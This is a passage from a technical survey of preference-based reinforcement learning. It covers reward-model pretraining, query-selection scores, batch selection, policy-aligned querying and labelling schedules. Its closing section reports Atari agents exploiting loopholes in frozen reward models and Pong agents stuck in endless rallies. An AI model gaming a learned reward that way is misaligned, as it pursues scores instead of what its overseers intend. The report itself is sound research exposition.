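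The preparation used far more labels than it saved. Each of the ten old tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 labels each, or 1.5 million labels in total. A program generated them from known reward functions. A person answering every four seconds would have needed nearly 1,700 hours. The method therefore makes sense when the old tasks already have reward functions, or at least trained policies. If only trained policies are available, Hejna and Sadigh suggest labelling a clip from the policy trained for a task as better than a clip from a policy trained for a different task.

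#### Tests with people and a real robot

The smaller budgets made it practical to use a human teacher. One experienced user gave 64 labels for closing a window and 100 for closing a door, counting skipped queries. PEBBLE failed completely on the window task. With the prepared reward model, the user skipped fewer queries and agreed more often with the true reward, probably because the arm soon began to handle the objects. Late in training, one query from the prepared model showed a closed window beside an open one, while PEBBLE's query at the same point showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The policy still starts from scratch, but a good first reward model quickly leads it to behaviour that a person can judge.

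The door-closing task shows how experience from earlier tasks can hinder learning. The pretrained reward model encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, but slamming the arm into the door also closes it, and PEBBLE made some progress that way. Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pretraining constrained the new reward model too much. They expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

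On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with simulated labels stopped about 6 centimetres from the target in a reaching task, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. This was still outside the 2.5 centimetres that Hejna and Sadigh had defined as success.

Researchers can also transfer the policy instead of the reward model. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) train an agent on many tasks, then use comparisons to identify the task the teacher has in mind. They choose queries they expect to be informative and allow for wrong answers, and they report substantially better feedback efficiency than their baselines. Hejna and Sadigh thought that adapting a policy would probably need more queries than adapting a reward model, because reinforcement learning is the harder problem, but they did not test this.

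### Learning from a log without rewards

Sometimes nobody has defined any related tasks, but there is a large log of the robot's past behavior. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use such logs to learn how the environment works before using any labels.

For each state and action, the method estimates how often the agent will later visit every other state, with visits further in the future counting for less. The value of an action under any reward function is then the estimated number of visits to each state times the reward there, summed over all states. Two neural networks, called forward and backward, store the estimates in compressed form. A list of 50 or 100 numbers, written z, represents each task, and a single policy takes z as an input and chooses actions for that task.

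Labels are needed only to find z. The backward network turns each clip into a list the same length as z, and the program scores the clip by how closely its list matches z. These scores replace the reward sums in the Bradley-Terry formula, so each label pulls z towards the preferred clip and away from the other one. An ordinary reward model has tens of thousands of weights to fit from the same labels. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the networks around the chosen z, which improves the results considerably.

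They tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, using logs from agents that had explored for novelty's sake. The new agents could not interact with the environment at all. With 2,000 labels from a simulated teacher, the average scores over five runs were as follows, on a scale that goes up to 1,000:

| Tasks (four of each) | Best earlier method | Forward-backward method |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 622 |
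| Two-legged walker | 254 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 847 |
| Moving a point through a maze | 338 | 571 |

The gap reflects better use of both the log and the labels, because the earlier methods struggle to learn any good policy from such aimless data. A second experiment is more informative about the labels. On the four-legged robot, reducing their number from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

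The results with human labels are less impressive. On two versions of a pen-turning task with 100 labels each, the method scored 70 and 89, while an earlier method scored 76 and 75. On a button-pressing task with 200 labels, it did about as well as the best alternative. The pen labels were also worse than chance. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of them contradicted the true reward in one version and 55% in the other. An agent that does well with such labels probably learned mainly from the log.

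More labels cannot make up for experience that is missing from the log. In the maze, the recorded agents started in the top left and seldom reached the bottom right. The new agent scored 927 when the goal was in the top left and 6 when it was in the bottom right. Collecting new data during training may help. In a preliminary test on the four-legged robot, a version that did so averaged 665, compared with 284 for Preference PPO.

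The method also needs more computation. The four walker tasks together took 18.5 hours of pre-training and 50 hours of fine-tuning on a GPU, compared with 44 hours in total for one earlier method. Only the pre-training can be reused for any further task with the same robot.

### Which start to choose

The choice depends mostly on what a developer already has:

| Available at the start | Suitable method | Cost in the experiments above | Sign that it is failing |
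|---|---|---|---|
| A person who can do the task through the agent's controls | Demonstrations, then comparisons | 12 to 84 minutes of expert play per Atari game | The teacher begins to prefer the agent's clips to the expert's |
| Related tasks with known rewards or trained policies | A prepared reward model | 1.5 million simulated labels | The agent keeps doing what the old tasks required |
| A large and varied log from the same robot | Forward-backward representations | 18.5 hours of pre-training, then fine-tuning for each task | The log hardly ever reaches the states where the task succeeds |
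| Only a simulator | Unsupervised pre-training | 10,000 steps | After practice, the agent still ignores the objects that matter |

If a task has many steps that must happen in order, a demonstration is usually the best of these options to try first, because random practice is unlikely to produce the whole sequence. In the Atari experiments, one recorded episode was often enough to make a difference. The imitation loss should be faded out when the teacher starts to prefer the agent's clips. Starting with demonstrations also makes sense on a physical robot, where an agent exploring from scratch can break things.

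Unsupervised pre-training takes so little effort for simulated walking and running that there is little reason to leave it out. It is less promising for a robot arm, where a reward model trained beforehand on similar tasks has produced much better results, at least with simulated teachers. The forward-backward method is the newest of the four and has the least evidence from human labels, but it is attractive when a log of experience already exists and new experience is hard to collect.

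Before collecting labels, a developer can show a teacher twenty pairs of clips of the starting policy's behaviour. If, for most pairs, the teacher cannot tell which clip is better, a different starting policy is likely to save more labels than a better method of choosing pairs.

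## Choosing the pairs whose answers teach the most

Even a good starting policy produces far more pairs than anyone could label. One episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 different clips of 50 steps, and those clips form more than 450,000 pairs. Programs therefore score a random sample of pairs and show the teacher the highest-scoring ones.

### The ideal score

A label is worth paying for if it leads to a better agent. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues accordingly name expected value of information as the ideal: the improvement that comes from training the agent on the updated reward model. For a single pair, it is

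EVOI = P(first) × V(first) + P(second) × V(second) − V(now)

P(first) is the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip. V(first) is the true return the agent would reach after learning from that answer, and V(now) is the true return it would reach without asking.

To find V(first), the program would have to add the imagined label, refit the reward model, retrain the policy and measure the result. It would then repeat this for the other answer and for every other candidate. With ten candidates per query, the 700 queries for a robot task in 2017 would have required 14,000 training runs. The true reward is also unknown, so each result would have to be averaged over all the reward functions that fit the labels so far. Lee and colleagues call the calculation intractable. Christiano and colleagues also considered it the ideal but left it to future work.

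Practical scores use a measure that is easier to compute than improvement in the agent, usually how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward function. An answer can reduce that uncertainty a lot and still barely improve the agent. Suppose a robot already walks well, and its reward models give conflicting predictions about which of two falls is worse. The answer might provide nearly a full bit of information, but it would hardly affect the policy, because the robot avoids both falls.

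Programs also choose each query without planning the ones after it. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in general. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a greedy program, which always picks the most informative next query, obtains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best possible sequence if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many queries. Guaranteeing 95% of the information takes about three times as many. The proof assumes a finite set of candidates and exact calculations, and the bound is for the worst case.

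### Scores based on predictions

Suppose an ensemble of three reward models predicts how likely the teacher is to choose the first clip in each of three pairs:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pair B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pair C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The models make conflicting predictions about pair A. For pair B, they all give each clip an equal chance of being preferred, as they would if the two clips looked the same. For pair C, they all predict that the first clip will probably be preferred.

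Uniform sampling does not use these predictions and gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. It needs no ensemble and almost no computation, so a more elaborate rule is worth using only if it performs better.

Disagreement sampling, the 2017 method, scores a pair by the variance of the predictions, which is their average squared distance from the mean. For pair A, the variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3, or 0.107. Pair C scores 0.002 and pair B scores zero.

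Entropy sampling computes H(p) from the average prediction, or from a single reward model's prediction. It favours pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, so A and B both get the maximum of 1 bit, and C gets 0.47. Its advantage is that it works without an ensemble.

Volume removal comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their reward function is a weighted sum of a few features of the robot's behaviour, and the program keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by how likely those weights made the answer. Weights that fit the answer badly lose most of their probability, and the total lost is the volume removed. The program looks for the pair that removes the most volume even if the teacher gives the less helpful answer:

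volume removed = min(1 − average P(first), 1 − average P(second))

If the three reward models represent three possible sets of weights, the scores are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. Sadigh's group wrote a program that constructed each pair from scratch by searching the continuous space of possible trajectories, instead of choosing among existing recordings. In a simulated driving task, it found the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not construct them.

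Pair B shows the weakness of this score. Two identical clips make every reward model predict 0.5, which gives the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove this for a version of the formula that averages over the two answers. They conclude that volume removal works in practice because the search usually gets stuck on another pair before finding this useless optimum. Even when the clips differ, they may be too similar to judge. For example, a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, would ask its owner to compare 4.9 with 5.1.

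Their alternative is mutual information, a measure from the statistical theory of optimal experimental design. It subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the reward function:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the teacher's own uncertainty, as the reward models predict it. For pair A, the calculation is 1 − (0.47 + 1.00 + 0.47) / 3, which gives 0.35 bits. For pair B it is 1 − 1, or zero, because all the uncertainty is noise that no label removes. The scores for all three pairs are:

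| Score | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.107 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Volume removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.35 bits | 0 bits | 0.01 bits |

In simulations and a user study, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by mutual information led to faster reward learning than choosing them by volume removal, and that people found the questions easier to answer. The two scores take about the same amount of computing.

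Disagreement and mutual information rank these three pairs in the same order, but they can differ when the predictions are close to certain. Compare a pair with predictions of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 with another at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.81. The first pair has slightly higher variance (0.0067 against 0.0054), but the second has more than twice the mutual information (0.052 bits against 0.019). For the second pair, the models' predicted chance that the second clip wins ranges from 1% to 19%, so that outcome would strongly favour one model over another.

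Both scores depend on the ensemble estimating its own uncertainty accurately. Three reward models can all predict 0.5 because the clips are equally good, or because none of the models has learned anything relevant yet. Before the first labels arrive, untrained models may give nearly the same reward to every clip. Mutual information will then be close to zero for every pair, even though almost any answer would help, so it makes sense to choose the first batch without these scores.

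### Choosing a whole batch

Programs rarely update the reward model after every answer. In the PEBBLE experiments with 1,400 labels, Lee and colleagues collected 70 labels per session for the four-legged robot Quadruped and 140 each for Cheetah and the two-legged Walker. The program scored all the pairs for a session with the same reward models, so it could not use the answer to one query to choose the next.

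The highest-scoring pairs in a batch are often near-duplicates. Two clips that start a few steps apart show almost the same behaviour and receive almost the same predictions, so if one pair scores very highly, dozens of slight variations on it do too. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) points out that the same thing happens when a program constructs its queries, because a small change in the trajectory hardly changes the score.

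A duplicate is worth less than its score suggests. If the batch contains pair A and a near-copy with the same predictions, the first answer provides 0.35 bits and the second adds only 0.22, assuming the teacher's mistakes on the two pairs are independent. The loss is greater when the predictions are closer to 0 or 1. With two reward models that predict 0.99 and 0.01, the first answer provides 0.92 bits and the repeat only 0.06, because the first answer has nearly settled which model is right.

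Asking one query at a time would avoid the problem, but the teacher would have to wait for each new query. In the method that Bıyık and Sadigh start from, the program must draw new samples of the weights and solve an optimisation problem before showing the next pair. Their batches shorten the total time but require more queries. Several people can also answer a batch in parallel, if the aim is not to learn one person's taste.

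They describe each pair by the difference between the features of its two trajectories, so that similar questions lie close together, and compare four ways of choosing a batch of b queries:

- Greedy selection takes the b pairs with the highest scores, duplicates included.
- Medoid selection starts with a larger set of high-scoring pairs, sorts them into b clusters, and takes the most central pair from each.
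- Boundary medoid selection first discards every pair in the interior of that set, then clusters the pairs on its outer edge. This usually spreads the queries further apart.
- Successive elimination finds the two pairs that are closest together, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until b pairs are left.

Bıyık and Sadigh prove a guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination, using the fact that both methods always keep the highest-scoring pair. With b × ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best strategy, where b is the batch size, either method removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would remove. For batches of 10 and a target of 95%, that is 30 times as many queries. The factor b appears because the guarantee is based only on the best query in each batch and leaves out any benefit from variety among the others.

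Coverage sampling ignores the predictions altogether. Lee and colleagues implement it in B-Pref by joining all the states in a pair's two clips into one list of numbers and measuring the distance between lists. The program looks for k pairs, called centres, such that no candidate is far from its nearest centre. Finding the best set is hard, so it builds one greedily. The usual procedure starts with any pair and repeatedly adds the candidate furthest from its nearest centre. The distance is crude because it treats the same two clips in the opposite order as a different pair, even though the question is the same.

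Selecting queries for coverage produces a varied batch, but many of the queries may have obvious answers. A hybrid method therefore first selects a larger set by disagreement or entropy, then picks the k centres from that set.

The size of the batches can also change during training. Lee and colleagues tried two schedules that kept the total number of labels the same. One started with batches twice the usual size and shrank them, while the other started with batches half the usual size and grew them. Neither schedule did much better than equal batches in most of their tasks.

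### Comparisons with uniform sampling

Christiano and colleagues tested disagreement sampling by replacing it with random queries and leaving the rest of their system unchanged. A simulated teacher gave 700 labels on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. They ran each condition five times on the robot tasks and three times on the Atari games. Disagreement sampling led to worse performance than random queries on some tasks.

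A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tried the same kind of ensemble on Atari. It did no better than uniform sampling and slowed updates to the reward model, so they chose clips uniformly in all their reported experiments. They give no scores for this comparison.

The PEBBLE results from 2021 are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling over ten runs, with 1,400 labels for each of the three walking and running tasks. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but neither helped on Walker or Cheetah. In the robot arm tasks, the three methods differed little at closing a drawer or opening a window, but disagreement and entropy sampling generally did better at opening a door or drawer, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole.

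One explanation is that the easier tasks left no room for improvement. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward. The sampling method made no difference on Walker and Cheetah, so uniform sampling must have nearly matched that agent there too. Better-chosen pairs might still have helped with 200 labels, but this comparison used only 1,400.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared six methods on Quadruped: uniform sampling, disagreement, entropy, coverage, and coverage combined with either disagreement or entropy. They ran PEBBLE ten times per method with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels, and averaged the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of extreme results. Disagreement and entropy on their own did best. Coverage did not improve on uniform sampling and took longer to compute. Choosing varied clips was apparently less useful than choosing pairs whose answers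 were uncertain, at least with this crude measure of distance.

They also counted how often each method led to a tie. The simulated teacher called a tie when the two clips' rewards differed by less than a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip. Disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other methods, yet their agents earned more reward. A simulated tie accurately indicates that two rewards are close, which is useful if the reward models predicted otherwise, so this result is consistent with the low value of pair B. On Quadruped, a teacher that called ties was more helpful than one that always picked the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference.

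People often have to guess on such close pairs. An error-free simulated teacher can detect a difference of 0.1% in reward, so experiments that use one hide the main weakness of entropy sampling. None of these four comparisons used human labels.

### Better estimates of uncertainty

With three reward models, the program has only three numbers from which to judge its uncertainty about a pair. Training more models gives a finer estimate but takes more computing. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead maintain a probability distribution from which they can draw as many reward models as they like. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

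1. The program trains one neural network on eight labels for 420 steps and saves its weights after every step.
2. It discards the first 20 copies and keeps every other one of the rest. From these 200 copies, it works out the main directions in which the weights moved.
3. It then describes any reward model by 200 numbers, which record how far to move the weights in each direction.
4. It stores a best estimate of these numbers and a table of how uncertain they are. After each label, an extended Kalman filter updates both. Engineers use this method to track things they can measure only imperfectly, such as a robot's position.
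5. To choose the next query, it draws 100 reward models from the distribution and computes the mutual information of the candidate pairs.

Restricting the search to 200 directions makes the filter practical. The full network has more than 4,300 weights, so the uncertainty table would need over 18 million entries instead of 40,000. Each update to the filter also uses only the newest label, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on all the labels to avoid forgetting the old ones.

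Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks (running and walking robots, a robot hand turning a pen, and mazes), using clips from existing recordings. For each task, after the eight initial labels, the program could choose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated teacher got roughly 5 to 15% of answers wrong. Zhou and Biyik measured how well the reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other pairs, averaged this over the whole series of queries, and repeated each test with 12 random seeds.

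One experiment compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of obtaining several reward models, running each method once with random pairs and once with pairs chosen by mutual information. A low p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

| Method | How it obtains several reward models | Gain from choosing pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Trains five networks separately | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
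| Laplace approximation | Fits a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | Draws many versions of the final layer by a guided random walk | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | Filters 200 directions in the weights | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing pairs helped the ensemble most and made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF. When both used chosen pairs, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Choosing pairs raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01, so with random pairs it was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen pairs. Switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF therefore improved the score more than choosing pairs did. Part of the lead existed before the first query, because PreferenceEKF seems to overfit the eight initial labels less. PreferenceEKF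 also did best when every method used five reward models, so its lead does not come just from using 100 instead of five.

The score used to choose pairs also mattered. With mutual information, all five methods did at least about as well as they did with random pairs, which was not true of the other scores. When Zhou and Biyik used disagreement or entropy, the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC, did no better than with random pairs. Disagreement made PreferenceEKF much worse on one pen-turning task and one maze. Overall, mutual information worked best, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Entropy had worked well in the 2021 Quadruped results, but the simulated teacher in that comparison made no mistakes.

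The gains disappeared when Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with crowd-sourced labels, using five seeds per task. No method predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. They suspect that the labels mixed the preferences of many people, which a model of a single teacher cannot represent. In that case, the program would treat differences between people as uncertainty about one reward function. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with labels from one person.

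Better reward models did not produce better agents when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards. All the methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward. These policies learned from fixed recordings, some of which showed expert behaviour. An agent can do well on such data by imitation even if its reward model is poor, so the test may have been unable to reveal a difference. The result is still a reason to judge a selection method by the agent's true return as well as by the accuracy of its reward model.

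PreferenceEKF's advantage in computing time is clearer. A run took 9.9 minutes with random pairs and 12.1 with chosen ones, roughly a fifth of the time an ensemble needed. Last-layer MCMC learned about as well but took 572 minutes with random pairs and 780 with chosen ones. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that it is unclear whether the filter would work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

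### When selection is worth its cost

Scoring a pair takes little extra computation if an ensemble already exists, because it requires only one prediction from each reward model. Mutual information uses the same predictions as disagreement and a few more lines of arithmetic, so there is little reason to prefer disagreement. Most of the extra computation goes into training the additional reward models or running a slow method such as MCMC.

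Selection is more likely to be worth this cost when labels are expensive. At the 2017 prices that Christiano and colleagues give, saving 1,000 of the 5,000 labels for an Atari game would pay for only about seven more hours of training. At a dollar per label, it would save $1,000.

Using fewer labels does not always save human time, because pairs with uncertain outcomes are often harder to judge. If they take 6 seconds each instead of 4, the program must use a third fewer labels to break even. Bıyık and colleagues account for the effort of answering with a rule that ends the queries when the best one available has too little expected value to justify that effort.

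Selection has the best chance of helping on a difficult task with a label budget too small for random pairs to cover. For a simple walking task with a generous budget, uniform sampling is a reasonable choice. In either case, it is useful to mix in some random pairs, perhaps one in ten, because they show how selection is working:

- The reward models disagree about very few candidates but often predict the random pairs wrongly. They probably share the same mistakes, so their agreement means little.
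- Disagreement about one kind of pair stays high after many labels. The teacher may be guessing, or several teachers may want different things.
- The teacher answers "can't tell" much more often on the chosen pairs, or contradicts earlier answers when the same pair comes up again. The program is then selecting noise.
- The pairs in a batch look alike. Smaller batches or successive elimination should help.
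- The reward model predicts new answers better and better, but the agent does not improve. The queries may concern behaviour that the agent has already abandoned, a problem called query-policy misalignment.

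## Asking about what the agent does now

A teacher's choice between two clips can greatly improve the reward model without making the agent any better at its task. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot trying to pick up blocks. The program shows the teacher the clips it rates as most informative, and the teacher's answer amounts to telling the robot not to harm people. That answer improves the reward model but doesn't help the robot learn to grip a block.

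Queries about outdated behaviour are mainly a problem for off-policy agents, because a replay buffer keeps clips from many stages of training. The version of PEBBLE that Hu and colleagues tested could choose clips from the last 100 episodes. On the two-legged walker, the teacher labelled ten pairs every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, so a query could show behaviour from five labelling sessions earlier. The agent may have learned to move quite differently since then.

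### An experiment with eight labels

Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on a simple navigation task. A point starts at position (1, 1) on a flat square and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving at most 1 unit along each axis per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. A simulated teacher labeled eight pairs of five-step clips, one pair at a time. After a random first query, PEBBLE chose the rest by uniform sampling, by disagreement, or from the clips it had collected most recently.

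Uniform and disagreement sampling typically picked clips from places that the current policy did not visit. Asking about recent clips led to much better performance. The reward function learned from recent clips differed from the true one, but it helped this agent more than the true one would have because it discouraged detours more strictly.

A short proof helps explain why accuracy in one region can be enough. Off-policy agents train a value function, a network that estimates the total future reward after each possible action. Averaged over the situations that the current policy visits, its error has a limit:

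value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error of the predicted rewards in those situations, and α is the value function's error in adding up predicted rewards. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ at 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to a value error of 1. Reward errors in situations the policy never visits do not appear in the formula.

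Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuition, and it covers only the value of the current policy. To improve, an agent must also compare its usual actions with ones it rarely takes, and the bound doesn't limit errors on those rare actions.

### Drawing queries from the latest episodes

Their method, QPA (for query-policy alignment), changes PEBBLE in three ways, with about 20 lines of code:

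- The teacher sees random pairs from the ten most recent episodes. The program needs only one reward model, because it does not rank the pairs.
- Half of the experience that the agent trains on comes from those same episodes and half from the whole replay buffer. The value function therefore gets extra practice where the reward model is most accurate.
- The program cuts 20 shorter pairs, of 35 to 45 steps, out of each labelled pair of 50-step clips and gives them all the same label.

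Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a 2022 method that builds on PEBBLE and also trains on labels supplied by its own reward model. PEBBLE and SURF both used disagreement sampling. These are average scores over five runs with a simulated teacher, with success rates for the robot arm tasks at the bottom:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Agent with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
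| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
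| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

On the walking task, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. On Cheetah, QPA did about as well with 60 labels as PEBBLE did with 140, and on the running Quadruped, it did about as well with 600 as PEBBLE did with 1,000. On the humanoid, QPA's score with 5,000 labels was nearly three times PEBBLE's, but neither agent had learned to stand.

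The robot arm results are much weaker evidence. QPA led PEBBLE by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the standard deviation between runs was as high as 43 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. QPA also drew on the last 30 or 60 episodes for these tasks, which made it more like PEBBLE.

The table compares complete methods, so it does not show how much the recent queries contributed. A separate test on Walker and Cheetah changed only the source of PEBBLE's queries. Scores rose considerably, and the actions in the chosen clips became much more likely under the current policy. Hu and colleagues also added the three changes one at a time and found that the full gain required both recent queries and the new mix of training experience. Cutting up the labelled clips usually helped.

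QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah with 100 labels from two human teachers, who could skip hard pairs. Skipped pairs did not count towards the 100, so the test does not measure how much of the teachers' time QPA saves. Agents trained on the human labels ran more naturally than agents trained on the simulated teacher's labels, which sometimes rolled over. The simulated teacher ranked behavior only by forward speed, so it rated a robot drifting forward on its back above one standing still.

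Hu and colleagues also use misalignment to explain why supposedly informative queries often do little better than random ones. This is plausible for PEBBLE, but it cannot explain the disappointing results of Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. Disagreement sampling did not reliably help in either system, even though both used recent clips. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy agents, and Hu and colleagues note that queries for such agents are already about current behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues used an off-policy agent but drew each new batch of clips from the latest round of training.

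### How far back to look

Including old clips in queries can hurt performance, even though some of them could show a rare success. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer, performance fell on the walking and running tasks. They argue that such queries find good behaviour only by chance. If a developer mixes in random pairs to check how selection is working, those pairs should therefore come from recent episodes too.

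A window can also be too short. Hu and colleagues tried windows of 5, 10 and 50 episodes. With 50, the advantage disappeared on the Quadruped running task. Shortening the window to 5 did not always improve performance further, perhaps because clips from so few episodes tend to look alike. They recommend 10, although a longer window is probably fine when the policy changes slowly.

*PB²* (2025) gets varied clips without using old ones. It trains several policies at once, one to maximise the learned reward and the others to behave differently, and draws its candidate pairs from the recent episodes of all of them. This requires more simulation.

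*UBP2* takes the opposite approach and ranks pairs from the entire replay buffer to avoid missing an informative comparison. Its score combines the predicted preference with uncertainty about the reward, which favours clips that might be very good. This does not necessarily conflict with the results for QPA. The agent in UBP2 plans ahead with a learned model of its environment, so rewards in places it has not visited lately can affect what it does next.

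An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings has no current behaviour to ask about. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses query efficiency in this setting by exploring within the recordings.

### Likelihood instead of age

Age is only a rough guide to whether a clip is out of date. A policy may change completely in one session, or hardly at all in a hundred episodes. The clip's log-likelihood under the current policy is a more direct measure:

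log-likelihood = sum over the clip's steps of log π(action | state)

Here π(action | state) is the probability, or for a robot with continuous controls the probability density, that the current policy assigns to the recorded action in the recorded state. If every action in a 50-step clip has probability 0.5, the sum is about −35. If every action has probability 0.1, the sum is about −115, and the clip shows behaviour that the agent now rarely shows. An old clip can still score well if the current policy would be likely to take the same actions.

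The formula does not check whether the agent still reaches the states in the clip. A robot that has stopped falling may still have a fixed way of getting up, so an old clip of it getting up would score well.

In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe PoLiCER, a method that uses policy likelihood to choose queries. They also warn that asking only about current behaviour can make the guidance too local, cause the model to overfit to the earliest labels, and lead the agent to overestimate how much reward it will get.

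An agent tends to overestimate value because it picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose three actions are each worth 5, but the estimates are 4, 5 and 6. The agent picks the third and overestimates its value by 1. Training then uses this estimate to update the value of the previous step, so the error spreads backwards through the episode. Such errors are more likely when the early labels cover a narrow range, because the reward model has to extrapolate beyond it. New labels should correct these errors, but a network that has fitted the first few labels too closely may adapt slowly.

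PoLiCER therefore resets the reward model and the value function trained on it, using the value function's outputs to decide on each reset. A reset discards the learned weights, but all the labels can still be used, because a fresh reward model can fit the early and late answers together. Resetting takes extra computation, and the agent may get worse for a while as the value function relearns. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed earlier methods on simulated walking, running and robot arm tasks.

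### When to ask

Christiano and colleagues saw bizarre behaviour when they collected every label at the start. In Pong, for example, some agents trained on about 5,000 of these early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Their rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

This probably happens because the first clips show an untrained Pong player, which loses most points and wins very few. From the labels on these clips, the reward model learns that losing a point is bad but has little chance to learn that winning one is good. A teacher who later compared an endless rally with a winning shot could correct this with a few answers, but in this test the queries had stopped by then.

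In the 2018 Atari experiments, agents learned to exploit frozen reward models. Ibarz and colleagues had taken these models from the end of the most successful run on each game, after the full schedule of 6,800 labels. New agents trained with them did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the start should have made the task easier.

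Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. If labelling continues, a loophole the agent frequently uses soon shows up in the clips, and the teacher can mark it down. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs with continued labelling, especially when the labels contained errors. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the same weakness more generally in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward models trained on a fixed set of labels are reliable only for behaviour similar to what the labels cover.

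#### Asking less often as training proceeds

Asking throughout training does not mean asking at a constant rate. The reward model needs many labels early, when it knows nothing, and fewer later, to keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour. For Atari, both groups made the labelling rate roughly proportional to

5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the number of steps so far. (For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 2 million instead of 5 million.) Applied to the full schedule in the 2018 experiments, which had 500 labels before training and 6,300 during it, the formula gives approximately these numbers:

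| Steps so far | Labels per million steps | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 525 | 500 |
| 5 million | 263 | 2,320 |
| 15 million | 131 | 4,140 |
| 25 million | 88 | 5,210 |
| 50 million | 48 | 6,800 |

More than three quarters of the labels arrive in the first half of training. The exact shape of the schedule may not matter much, since batches that grew or shrank did little better than equal ones in B-Pref.

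Stopping the labels early seems to matter more. On the Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stalled after the last label. When Hu and colleagues gave it more labels and spread them throughout training, it ended with a higher score than the true-reward agent on the running task. The larger number of labels may explain part of this improvement.

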